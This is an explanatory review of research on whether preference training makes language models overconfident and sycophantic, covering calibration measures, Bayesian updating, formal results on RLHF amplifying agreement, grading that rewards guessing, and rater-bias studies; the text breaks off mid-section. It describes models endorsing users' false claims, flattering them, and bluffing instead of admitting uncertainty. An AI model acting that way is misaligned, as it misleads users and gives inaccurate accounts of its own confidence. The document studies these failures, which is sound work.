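# Does preference training make language models too certain and too agreeable? The evidence on calibration, sycophancy and contradictory evidence

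## What the question means and how it can be measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then tune it to work as an assistant. Part of this tuning, called preference training, uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Preference training has done much to make chatbots helpful and pleasant to use, but critics suspect that tuning a model towards answers people like may also make it sound surer than it should, agree too readily with the user, and dismiss facts that do not fit its answer.

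Suppose a user asks a chatbot what year a bridge opened. The chatbot answers 1932 and, when asked, puts its confidence at 90%. The user then pastes in a page from a local history website that gives the year as 1934. The chatbot can lower its confidence to reflect how reliable the page seems, which may or may not mean changing its answer. It can ignore the page and repeat 1932 at 90%. Or it can apologise and say the bridge certainly opened in 1934, based on one page of unknown quality. The last two responses are opposite mistakes, and critics blame preference training for both.

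### The stages of training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, developers produce a base model by training it on billions or trillions of examples. A base model contains a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions, and it may well follow a question with another question.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers to prompts. Preference training often comes next. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They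 then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Another form of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses less compute. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each answer as right or wrong, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. The score does not depend on anyone's preferences.

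Not all developers follow this conventional order. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, puts RLHF last of its eight stages, to improve open-ended answers that a program can't check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers often skip preference training for models built for checkable reasoning and agent work.

The word "preference" can also mislead. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and intermediate versions are open to anyone. Many of the preference pairs used to train them involved no rater. The preferred answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. For other pairs, a GPT model acted as judge. Any effect of such training on a model's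 certainty does not come from human vanity, except to the extent that the larger model or the judge absorbed human tastes from its own training.

The training stages can have different effects. In the 32-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers, rose from 42.2 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO, then fell to 59.8 after RLVR. The score on a set of mathematics problems rose throughout, from 74.4 to 86.6 to 93.4. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot therefore measures the combined effect of several kinds of training. To attribute a change to preference training, researchers need the versions from just before and just after it. Few developers release these versions. Besides Olmo 3, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) provides one from every major stage.

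### What "stability and smoothness" could mean

Critics often say that chatbots are optimised for stability and smoothness. The phrase has no standard technical meaning in this setting, and people who use it may mean any of four things.

One reading is closeness to the starting model. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, a term that grows as the tuned model's probabilities for its answers drift from the starting model's. Developers add it to keep the language model from learning to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly. The relevant evidence is formal theory, which can derive the distribution of answers the penalty favours. Not all training uses the penalty. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, point out that the RLVR stage of Olmo 3 has none. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that a weaker restraint remains even then,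 because common algorithms clip each update, which limits how far a single step can move the model. Many small steps can still add up to a large change.

Stability can also mean repeatability, or getting the same answer when one asks again. This can be tested by sampling a model many times before and after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. Post-training made the outputs more alike. On the main index, the average distance between two outputs fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the reasoning version and 0.11 in the chat version. SFT removed more diversity than DPO, contrary to what the critics would expect. In the reasoning version, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO only 4%; in the chat version, the figures were 38% and 23%. Versions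 that went straight from the base model to RLVR kept 93% of its diversity.

Repeating an answer is an ambiguous sign that a model is too certain, because a model that has learned the right answer will also give it every time. Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a test of short programming problems.

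In everyday use, smoothness more often refers to a style of fluent answers that leave no loose ends. Studies of raters and reward models are relevant to this style, as are observations of public chatbots, but it is hard to measure. In *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, Ryan SangBaek Kim describes a 2026 study of more than 9,000 model responses to moral dilemmas, some of which drifted from the particulars of the case into generic reassurance. Three trained raters judged 1,500 of the responses for whether the model had stopped engaging with the conflict. Any two of them agreed about 57% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.04 or 0.05. Kim varied the sampling settings and the persona in the prompt, not the stage of training, so the study cannot show whether preference training produces the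 smooth style.

Finally, engineers call a training run stable if the error falls steadily instead of growing out of control, and mathematicians call a function smooth, loosely speaking, if small changes in the input never make the output jump. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that in small controlled experiments where reward was rare, removing the KL penalty from a common algorithm made training unstable, with the error rising over the course of the run. Such findings have almost no bearing on the critics' claim, because a stable run can still produce an overconfident or underconfident model.

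Dismissing evidence is different from all four. A model may stay close to its base version and repeat itself in polished prose, yet still change its answer when it should. Only experiments that give a model contrary evidence directly test whether it does, and they need a standard for how much the answer should change.

### How far evidence should move an answer

Bayes' rule supplies the standard. It is easiest to use with odds: a confidence of 90% that the answer is right means odds of 9 to 1. The evidence enters as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. The rule is then

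odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the history website in the example is careless and contradicts a correct date one time in five and a wrong date four times in five. The contradiction is then four times more likely if 1932 is wrong than if it is right. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so the odds that 1932 is right fall from 9:1 to 9:4. The chatbot should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 90% to 9/13, or 69%. A model that treats the page as noise stays at 90%, which would be correct only if the page were equally likely to contradict a right date and a wrong one, a likelihood ratio of 1. A model that drops to 10% makes the opposite mistake, because only evidence 81 times more likely under a wrong answer would justify moving the odds from 9:1 to 1:9.

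Now suppose the user offers no page and just types "are you sure?". People ask that about right answers nearly as often as about wrong ones. Even if they asked it 1.2 times as often about wrong answers, the odds that the answer is right would only fall to 7.5 to 1, or 88%, so the model should stay about 90% confident.

The same model can make both errors, staying 90% confident despite the website's evidence but abandoning its answer when the user merely questions it. Overconfidence and sycophancy are therefore separate errors, and a test that only counts how often a model changes its mind can't distinguish them. A low count may mean that the model had good reason to keep its answers or that it ignored evidence, and a high count may mean that it responded to evidence or that it gave in too easily.

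In real cases, researchers are not given a likelihood ratio. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) obtains one by asking the model for four probabilities: how likely an outcome is, how likely the evidence is if the outcome occurs, how likely the evidence is if it does not, and how likely the outcome is given the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the value the fourth should have, based on the first three, and the error is the difference between that value and the model's answer. The method does not require a known correct answer, so it works for moral judgements and forecasts. However, it tests only coherence, so a model with absurd views about the website could pass.

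*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) makes a similar comparison using the probabilities that a model assigns to words, and reports the correlation between the expected and observed changes in log odds. This correlation shows whether the model updates more on stronger evidence, but not whether it updates enough. A model that always made half the expected change would still have a correlation of 1.

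*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) instead adds up how far a model's odds move, measured in decibans. The number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, so the website's factor of four is 6 decibans. After 16 pieces of evidence, Claude Opus 5 had moved 1.4 decibans towards the truth (a factor of about 1.4), the least of the models tested, and Qwen3 without its reasoning mode had moved 4.4 (a factor of about 2.7), the most. Models can be compared on this measure because it does not depend on where they start, but a small movement is a fault only if the evidence was strong.

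A confidence figure also does not show how firmly a model holds it. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both put the chance of heads at 50%, assuming they started with no opinion about the coin. After one more head, the first should move to 60% and the second only to 51%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. To measure the weight, they added sixteen new tosses and compared how strongly the final prediction depended on the old tosses and on the new ones.

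Old tosses should have counted as much as the same number of new ones, regardless of how they were presented. Across nine chat models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 old tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones when they were listed in order, and as much as 9 to 151 when only the counts were given. When the models first wrote down the counts in a reasoning step, the range was 58 to 67 for both forms. The same model can therefore appear resistant to new evidence or easily swayed by it, depending on how an experimenter words the evidence. Li and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show whether preference training contributes to this effect.

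### Calibration and the kinds of confidence

The first question is whether the model's 90% confidence was justified before any new evidence arrived. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. It differs from accuracy, because a model that is right only 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it always claims 60% confidence.

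The usual summary measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, and since the groups are the same size, the ECE is 0.10.

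A low ECE can make a model's confidence look more informative than it is. If the same model had claimed 65% for all 200 answers, its ECE would have been zero, because 130 of them were right, but its confidence would no longer have distinguished the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) therefore also discusses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. In the example, the model scores 0.245. It would score 0.2275 by claiming 65% throughout, and 0.225 by claiming 70% for the first group and 60% for the second.

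Both measures need a number for confidence. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write, so a researcher can read off the probability of the answer. The researcher can also ask the model to state how sure it is. Users usually see neither number, only whether the model hedges in prose, with phrases such as "probably" or "I may be wrong about this".

These signals can give very different results. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested models on a standard set of multiple-choice questions and sorted confidence into ten groups. For the chat version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, the ECE was 0.14 when they used the probabilities of the answer tokens and 0.68 when they asked for a percentage. Part of the difference arose because they asked for a percentage on every option, including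 the three wrong ones. Other researchers have found that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities in tuned models. The layout of the prompt also matters. Averaged over six models, stated percentages were 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. A calibration finding therefore applies to the signal that was measured, and may not apply to what a user reads on the screen.

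Evidence on the most widely used systems is limited. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The earlier GPT-4 report had included some. Most of what researchers know about calibration therefore comes from open models, which are often smaller.

### Sycophancy and abstention

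Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Sharma and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, and this definition is popular among researchers, according to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes between agreeing with a user's false claim, praising the user, and genuinely agreeing with a true claim. The paper counts only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, since a model that can't answer correctly on its own may have good reason to defer to a user who seems to know the answer.

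That restriction leaves out uncertain questions, where a user's opinion is evidence and some movement towards it is reasonable. To account for this, Atwell and colleagues attributed the same opinion first to a named third person and then to the user. The user's opinion shifted GPT-4o-mini's log odds by 0.40, but the third person's had already shifted them by 0.32. Without that comparison, the whole shift would have been attributed to sycophancy. They also found that when a model under-reacted to evidence, a sycophantic shift often brought it closer to the coherent answer by accident, so one error can hide the other.

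*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy, none of which examines whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Counts of changed answers are easier to defend than claims about fawning or insincerity, because those claims assume a motive.

A model can also decline to answer when it is uncertain, which researchers call abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as refusal to answer and treats it as a matter of degree, from a plain "I don't know" to a statement that the model cannot answer, followed by a guess. The definition also includes safety refusals, such as declining a dangerous request. These have little to do with uncertainty, and a model can readily refuse dangerous requests without ever abstaining on factual questions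 it cannot answer.

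## Theory: what preference training and pass-or-fail scoring reward

Whether a model agrees, hedges or says "I don't know" depends partly on which of those responses scored highest in training. Theorists can work out how a model would behave if training perfectly maximised the score under a given rule. Their results show which direction the rule pushes a model, under certain assumptions about raters and the training process.

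### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model endorse false claims more often. They start from the usual training objective, in which the language model should maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model.

The reward is the reward model's score. The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the tuned model gives, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become since the start of training. The number β sets the balance between the two terms. A large β weakens the KL penalty, so training pushes harder towards high-scoring answers.

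This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best achievable distribution of answers is

tuned probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z,

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In one of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues use, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if a person stops exercising, and wrongly adds that the answer is probably yes. Suppose the starting model endorses this guess 40% of the time and corrects it the other 60%. Suppose also that every endorsement scores 1, every correction scores 0.5, and β is 2. Endorsements then get a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and corrections a weight of exp(1), or 2.72. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 2.96 and 1.63, which add up to a Z of 4.59. The tuned model endorses the false claim 64% of the time (2.96/4.59).

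Training multiplies the odds that the model endorses a claim by exp(β × reward gap), which is 2.72 here. Bayes' rule also multiplies odds, but by a factor that comes from evidence. The false claim gets the same boost as it would from evidence that is 2.72 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, even though the reward gap reflects only what scores well.

If a model starts out endorsing the claim 2% of the time, the same training raises that to about 5%. The rise is 3 percentage points instead of 24 because the shift is proportional to the probability of endorsement times the probability of correction, which is small when the model nearly always gives one response. For this reward gap, the shift is largest when the starting rate is about 38%. Preference training therefore adds the most agreement on questions where the model was unsure. Even the smaller rise makes the false answer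 more than twice as common.

Training of this kind can only reweight answers that the model might already have given, because an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. DPO aims at the same solution. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO's implied reward for an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability of giving that answer to the starting model's.

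In practice, answers of the same kind can get different scores, so the general theorem uses a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Training changes the rate of any behaviour by that behaviour's covariance with exp(β × reward), taken across the starting model's answers and divided by Z. In the example, the covariance is 1.12 and Z is 4.59, which gives the same rise of 24 points.

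Under weak optimisation (a small β), the condition simplifies, and agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, the average can give the wrong prediction, because a few answers with very high scores dominate the exponential. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a case like this one. Every agreeing answer scores 1. Nine corrections in ten score 0, but the tenth is an excellent explanation that scores 3, so corrections average only 0.3. With a β of 0.5, agreement rises from 40% to 45%, but with a β of 2 it falls to 11%, because the tuned model now mostly writes the excellent explanation. In the same way, a few flattering answers with very high scores could raise agreement.

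### How raters' bias enters the reward

None of this explains why an agreeing answer would score higher in the first place. In RLHF the scores come from comparisons, and developers usually fit them with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

log odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = reward of A − reward of B.

The reward gap of 0.5 in the muscle example therefore corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, a mild bias with odds of 1.65 to 1. Training raises those odds to the power β, then multiplies the starting model's odds of agreeing by the result. With a β of 2, the raters' odds of 1.65 to 1 become 2.72 to 1. RLHF amplifies sycophancy in this sense, which requires both a biased reward and enough optimisation.

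Shapira and colleagues define raters' bias on a prompt as the average log odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward if and only if this bias is positive. The bias can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. They prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are about −0.09 because their strong rejection of the absurd answer outweighs their mild preference for agreement in the other pairs. The reward therefore slightly favours correction.

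The Bradley-Terry model can also fit raters' choices badly, for instance if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The guarantee then holds only if the raters' bias is large compared with the model's errors in predicting their choices. In one constructed case, the raters' bias is +0.32, but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07.

Bias here means a preference for the user's side, whichever side that is. Raters with this preference would produce a sycophantic reward even if the training prompts covered both sides of every dispute equally. Sharma and colleagues found such a preference in real comparison data, but the theory does not specify its cause. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, raters who judge answers to their own prompts should produce a more sycophantic reward than raters who judge answers to other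 people's prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification.

The same formula predicts less agreement when truthful answers earn a higher reward. If the two scores in the muscle example are swapped, so that corrections score 1 and endorsements 0.5, training lowers the endorsement rate from 40% to 20%. RLVR should therefore reduce agreement with false claims on questions that a program can check.

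Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's suggested answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

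On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction. The experiment may still overstate how often it favoured agreement, because the two instructions produced responses that differed in style as well as content. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would appear to favour agreement, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts were also odd tests of accuracy, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

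Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction about drift in a second experiment. They drew several answers from a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Increasing the number of draws in this method, called best-of-N, has a similar effect to training with a larger β. As the theory predicts, more draws led to more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and to fewer on the other prompts. A version of the same model tuned with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version across the full set of prompts. This is compatible with a reward that favours correction on most prompts, because the overall change also depends on the size of the reward gap on each prompt and on how unsure the model was to begin with.

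### Why high scores favour a single answer

Answers that score well can mislead users in ways other than agreeing with them. Suppose the user has expressed no opinion, and a model's information makes it 70% likely that a bridge opened in 1932 and 30% likely that it opened in 1934. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model always answers 1932, it scores 0.70 on average. If it answers 1932 70% of the time and 1934 30% of the time, it averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. Answering 1934 even occasionally lowers the average, so a model trained only to maximise its score should answer 1932 every time.

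Pre-training, by contrast, scores a model on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is a proper scoring rule. A base model that can't tell which year is right does best by giving the two years probabilities of 70% and 30%. So the same model may assign 70% to an answer before tuning and nearly 100% afterwards without having learned anything new about the bridge.

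A KL penalty softens the effect. Across many questions on which the model is 70% sure, the likelier answer earns 0.4 more on average than the other. With a β of 2, the formula raises the likelier answer's probability from 70% to 84%, and a β of 10 raises it to over 99%, although that answer is still correct only 70% of the time.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine a related problem in which people, not the evidence, are divided. Even if only 51% of raters prefer one answer, a model that maximises reward without a KL penalty will always give that answer. Xiao and colleagues argue that adding the penalty does not reliably protect the minority's choice, because it biases the model towards the starting model, which nobody has trained to reflect what people prefer. In extreme cases the minority's choice almost disappears,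 which they call preference collapse.

Suppose raters split 70 to 30 between two answers. If the starting model gives both equally often and β is 1, the tuned model also splits 70 to 30. If the starting model already favours the majority's answer by 9 to 1, the odds become 21 to 1, and the tuned model gives that answer 95% of the time, even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also uses the term preference collapse, but for training without a KL penalty. This explanation is compatible with the one that attributes collapse to the penalty, because both follow from the formula. Without a penalty, the answer with the highest reward gets all the probability, while with one, the tuned model keeps the starting model's imbalance and multiplies it.

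Xiao and colleagues also replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety. Their measure of the mismatch between a tuned model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT model. The choice of penalty evidently matters in practice, though most of the mismatch remained.

Whether such a collapse is a fault depends on the question. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that wants to know whether its customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat one. A chatbot that always recommends the majority's choice hides how divided the customers are. But a user who asks for the date of a bridge wants a chatbot that is 70% sure of 1932 to answer "1932" or, better, "probably 1932" every time, rather than 1934 three times in ten.

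This is the basis of an objection to some of the evidence that tuning damages calibration. After tuning, the token probability measures how likely the model is to give an answer, which is no longer the same as how likely the answer is to be right. If an experimenter forces a model to pick one of two answers and reads its confidence from the token probabilities, a model that always picks the more likely answer appears 100% confident but is right 70% of the time, so it looks badly overconfident. Yet it may still have the same information about the bridge, and it might still answer 70% if asked for a number.

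The objection shows only that a model's information *could* survive, and a separate test is needed to show that it did. Users also can no longer tell from the token probabilities how uncertain the model is, and a reward for right answers doesn't teach the model to state its uncertainty in words. Whether the tuned model writes "probably" depends on how raters score answers that contain it.

The same reasoning complicates experiments with contrary evidence. In the example of the local history website, the evidence should lower the confidence in 1932 from 90% to 69%. A model that always gives its more likely answer would say 1932 both before and after reading the page, and so would appear to have ignored it. If a second, equally reliable page also gave 1934, the confidence in 1932 would fall to 36% and the model would switch to 1934, which could make it seem too easily swayed even though its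 beliefs were sensible throughout.

### Why pass-or-fail scoring favours guessing

A model could avoid both answers by saying that it doesn't know, but many tests discourage this, as Kalai and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model knows only that the bridge opened in the 1930s, a random guess among the ten years scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. A guess never scores worse than "I don't know", and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right.

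*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a formal version of this result, in which abstaining is never among the best responses under such grading. It lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues add that when a language model does the grading, it may sometimes mark a bluff as correct, which makes guessing even more attractive.

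Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. The test sets a confidence threshold t, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the deduction for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, so it should answer. If it is 70% sure, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A threshold of 0.9 requires a deduction of 9 points, and a threshold of 0 requires none,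 which is the same as pass-or-fail grading.

Negative marking is familiar from school exams. The proposal's new element is a threshold stated in the instructions. Without it, the best policy depends on a penalty that the test-taker has to guess. Stating the threshold also allows a stricter test, because a well-calibrated model should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to training by averaging the marking rule over a range of thresholds. One choice of range gives a reward based on the Brier score.

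Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose a less disruptive change, which they regard as compatible with the first proposal. Benchmarks would keep their current scores and also report a measure of calibration. This would make overconfidence visible, but a developer who cared only about the main score would still gain by encouraging models to guess.

The arithmetic behind the argument about guessing is correct, but how much the argument explains depends on where developers use pass-or-fail scores. In RLVR, the training reward is often a pass-or-fail score, so the argument applies directly. Benchmark scores affect training only indirectly, for instance when developers keep the version of a model that scores best.

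Preference training need not follow the pass-or-fail rule at all, because raters can give "I don't know" whatever value they like. In general, answering pays only if the model's confidence exceeds

(score for "I don't know" − score for a wrong answer) ÷ (score for a right answer − score for a wrong answer).

Suppose raters give right answers 1 on average, wrong answers 0 and "I don't know" 0.3. The threshold for answering is then 30% confidence, so preference training would encourage some abstention, while pass-or-fail scoring encourages none. But suppose the raters can't check the facts and give wrong answers 0.8 because they read well. Admitting ignorance then scores lower than a wrong answer, so the model would maximize its score by never doing it. We can't tell from theory alone which case is closer to reality, because that depends on how well raters detect errors and how they rate an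 honest "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* asserts that RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct, but its proof about grading doesn't establish this.

Preference training and RLVR may therefore cause different problems. If raters like agreement, preference training makes a model more sycophantic. RLVR, in which a program checks the answers, doesn't reward pleasing the user, but it may not reward admitting ignorance either. A chatbot trained with both could have both problems, or one stage could partly undo the effects of the other.

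### Literal stability and smoothness

Two papers address stability and smoothness in the engineering and mathematical senses, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Stability as a Liability*, argue that stable training makes a model's output repetitive. They study ordinary training on text, in which the model learns to make the training examples probable. According to their theorem, if such training stabilizes, the model puts nearly all its probability on a tiny set of outputs compared with all possible sequences of tokens. They call this mode collapse.

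The set in their proof contains every distinct output in the training data. A model that reproduced 1,000 different training sentences, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, would satisfy the theorem without losing any of the data's variety. To show a loss of variety, the proof would have to show that the model drops some of the training examples. Under the training objective that Meng and colleagues use, dropping examples increases the model's error, although they claim that it doesn't. If two sentences are equally common in the data and a model gives one a probability of 99% and the other 1%, its error is higher than if it gave each 50%, and the error grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero.

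Their experiments do show a collapse. They trained versions of GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models, with an added feedback mechanism that stabilises the statistics of the model's output. Common words made up 22% to 28% of the output without the feedback, 56% to 68% with weak feedback, and 100% in every run with strong feedback. But the training error fell smoothly at all three settings, including the one without feedback, where the output stayed varied. The added mechanism is therefore a more likely cause of the collapse than stable training itself. The experiments involved no preference training and did not measure calibration, so they provide little evidence on whether tuned chatbots are too certain.

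Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, report a benefit from making a model's representations smoother. Representations are the long lists of numbers that a language model turns its input into and passes through its many layers. Jukić and Šnajder added a training penalty on how fast these representations change when the input changes slightly, and on how sharply that rate varies. They tested the models on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence.

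For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the penalty lowered the average ECE on six yes-or-no tasks from 0.034 to 0.017 and the Brier score from 0.167 to 0.089. The average score over eight tasks rose from 0.868 to 0.895. Calibration also improved in the other four models tested. More smoothing did not always help, since applying part of the penalty to 50 dimensions of each representation instead of 10 lowered Llama 2's average score from 0.895 to 0.880.

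The results give no sign that a smooth model misses small but important differences, such as a date that changes from 1932 to 1934. On a task that involved judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, where a single word can decide the answer, Llama 2's score rose from 0.912 to 0.951. The study contradicts any general claim that mathematical smoothness makes language models overconfident, but it leaves open whether a polished style of answer does. The models were classifiers trained to choose a label, and their confidence was the probability of that label. They didn't write prose or respond to a user who disagreed.

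### What determines the size of the effects

The formulas give directions more readily than amounts. With the reward gap of 0.5 from the muscle example, the rate at which a tuned model endorses a false claim depends heavily on β:

| Starting rate | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% | 75% |
| 40% | 46% | 64% | 99% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | over 99% |

The top row shows that a model's initial confidence does not always protect it from learning to agree. Shapira and colleagues write that the effect practically vanishes when the starting model is confident, which is true for moderate values of β. But under strong optimisation, even a claim that the model almost never endorsed can become its usual answer.

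There is no simple way to tell which column applies to a real chatbot. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between reward models. Developers also stop training before a model reaches the solution, and Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to have used early stopping to limit the bias. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model applies what it learns from one prompt to others. Raters who reward warmth in conversations about personal problems may or may not make a model more agreeable about arithmetic. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, and that real training has neither.

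Measurements from Olmo 3 show that practice can depart far from the idealised result. Its RLVR stage has no KL penalty, so in theory a model could maximise the reward without keeping more than one answer to each question. But the versions Karouzos and colleagues tested that were trained with RLVR alone kept nearly all of the base model's diversity.

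## Studies of raters and reward models: whether confidence and agreement are rewarded

Preference training makes a model more agreeable, or less willing to hedge, only if the reward favours such answers. Researchers have looked for this bias in the choices of people who compare answers and in the scores of reward models trained on those choices. Agreement and confidence need separate tests, because a rater who likes firm answers may not care whether they agree with the user.

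### Agreement in comparison data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed a sample of 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had used to train the reward model for Claude 2. In each comparison, a person had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the odds that people choose an answer when the other features are equal.

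The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer. No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement alone would raise an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 56% at most. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of about 0.24, roughly half the gap in the muscle example.

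Holding the other features equal separates the effect of agreement from the effects of tone and quality, but only to the extent that GPT-4 labelled them accurately. If agreeing answers were also better written in some way that none of the 23 features captured, the regression would overestimate the effect of agreement.

### Corrections and persuasive falsehoods

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared truthful and sycophantic answers. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from the TruthfulQA benchmark and a podcast about health fads, and the rest written by GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed persuasively, one corrected the user without an explanation, and one corrected the user with an explanation.

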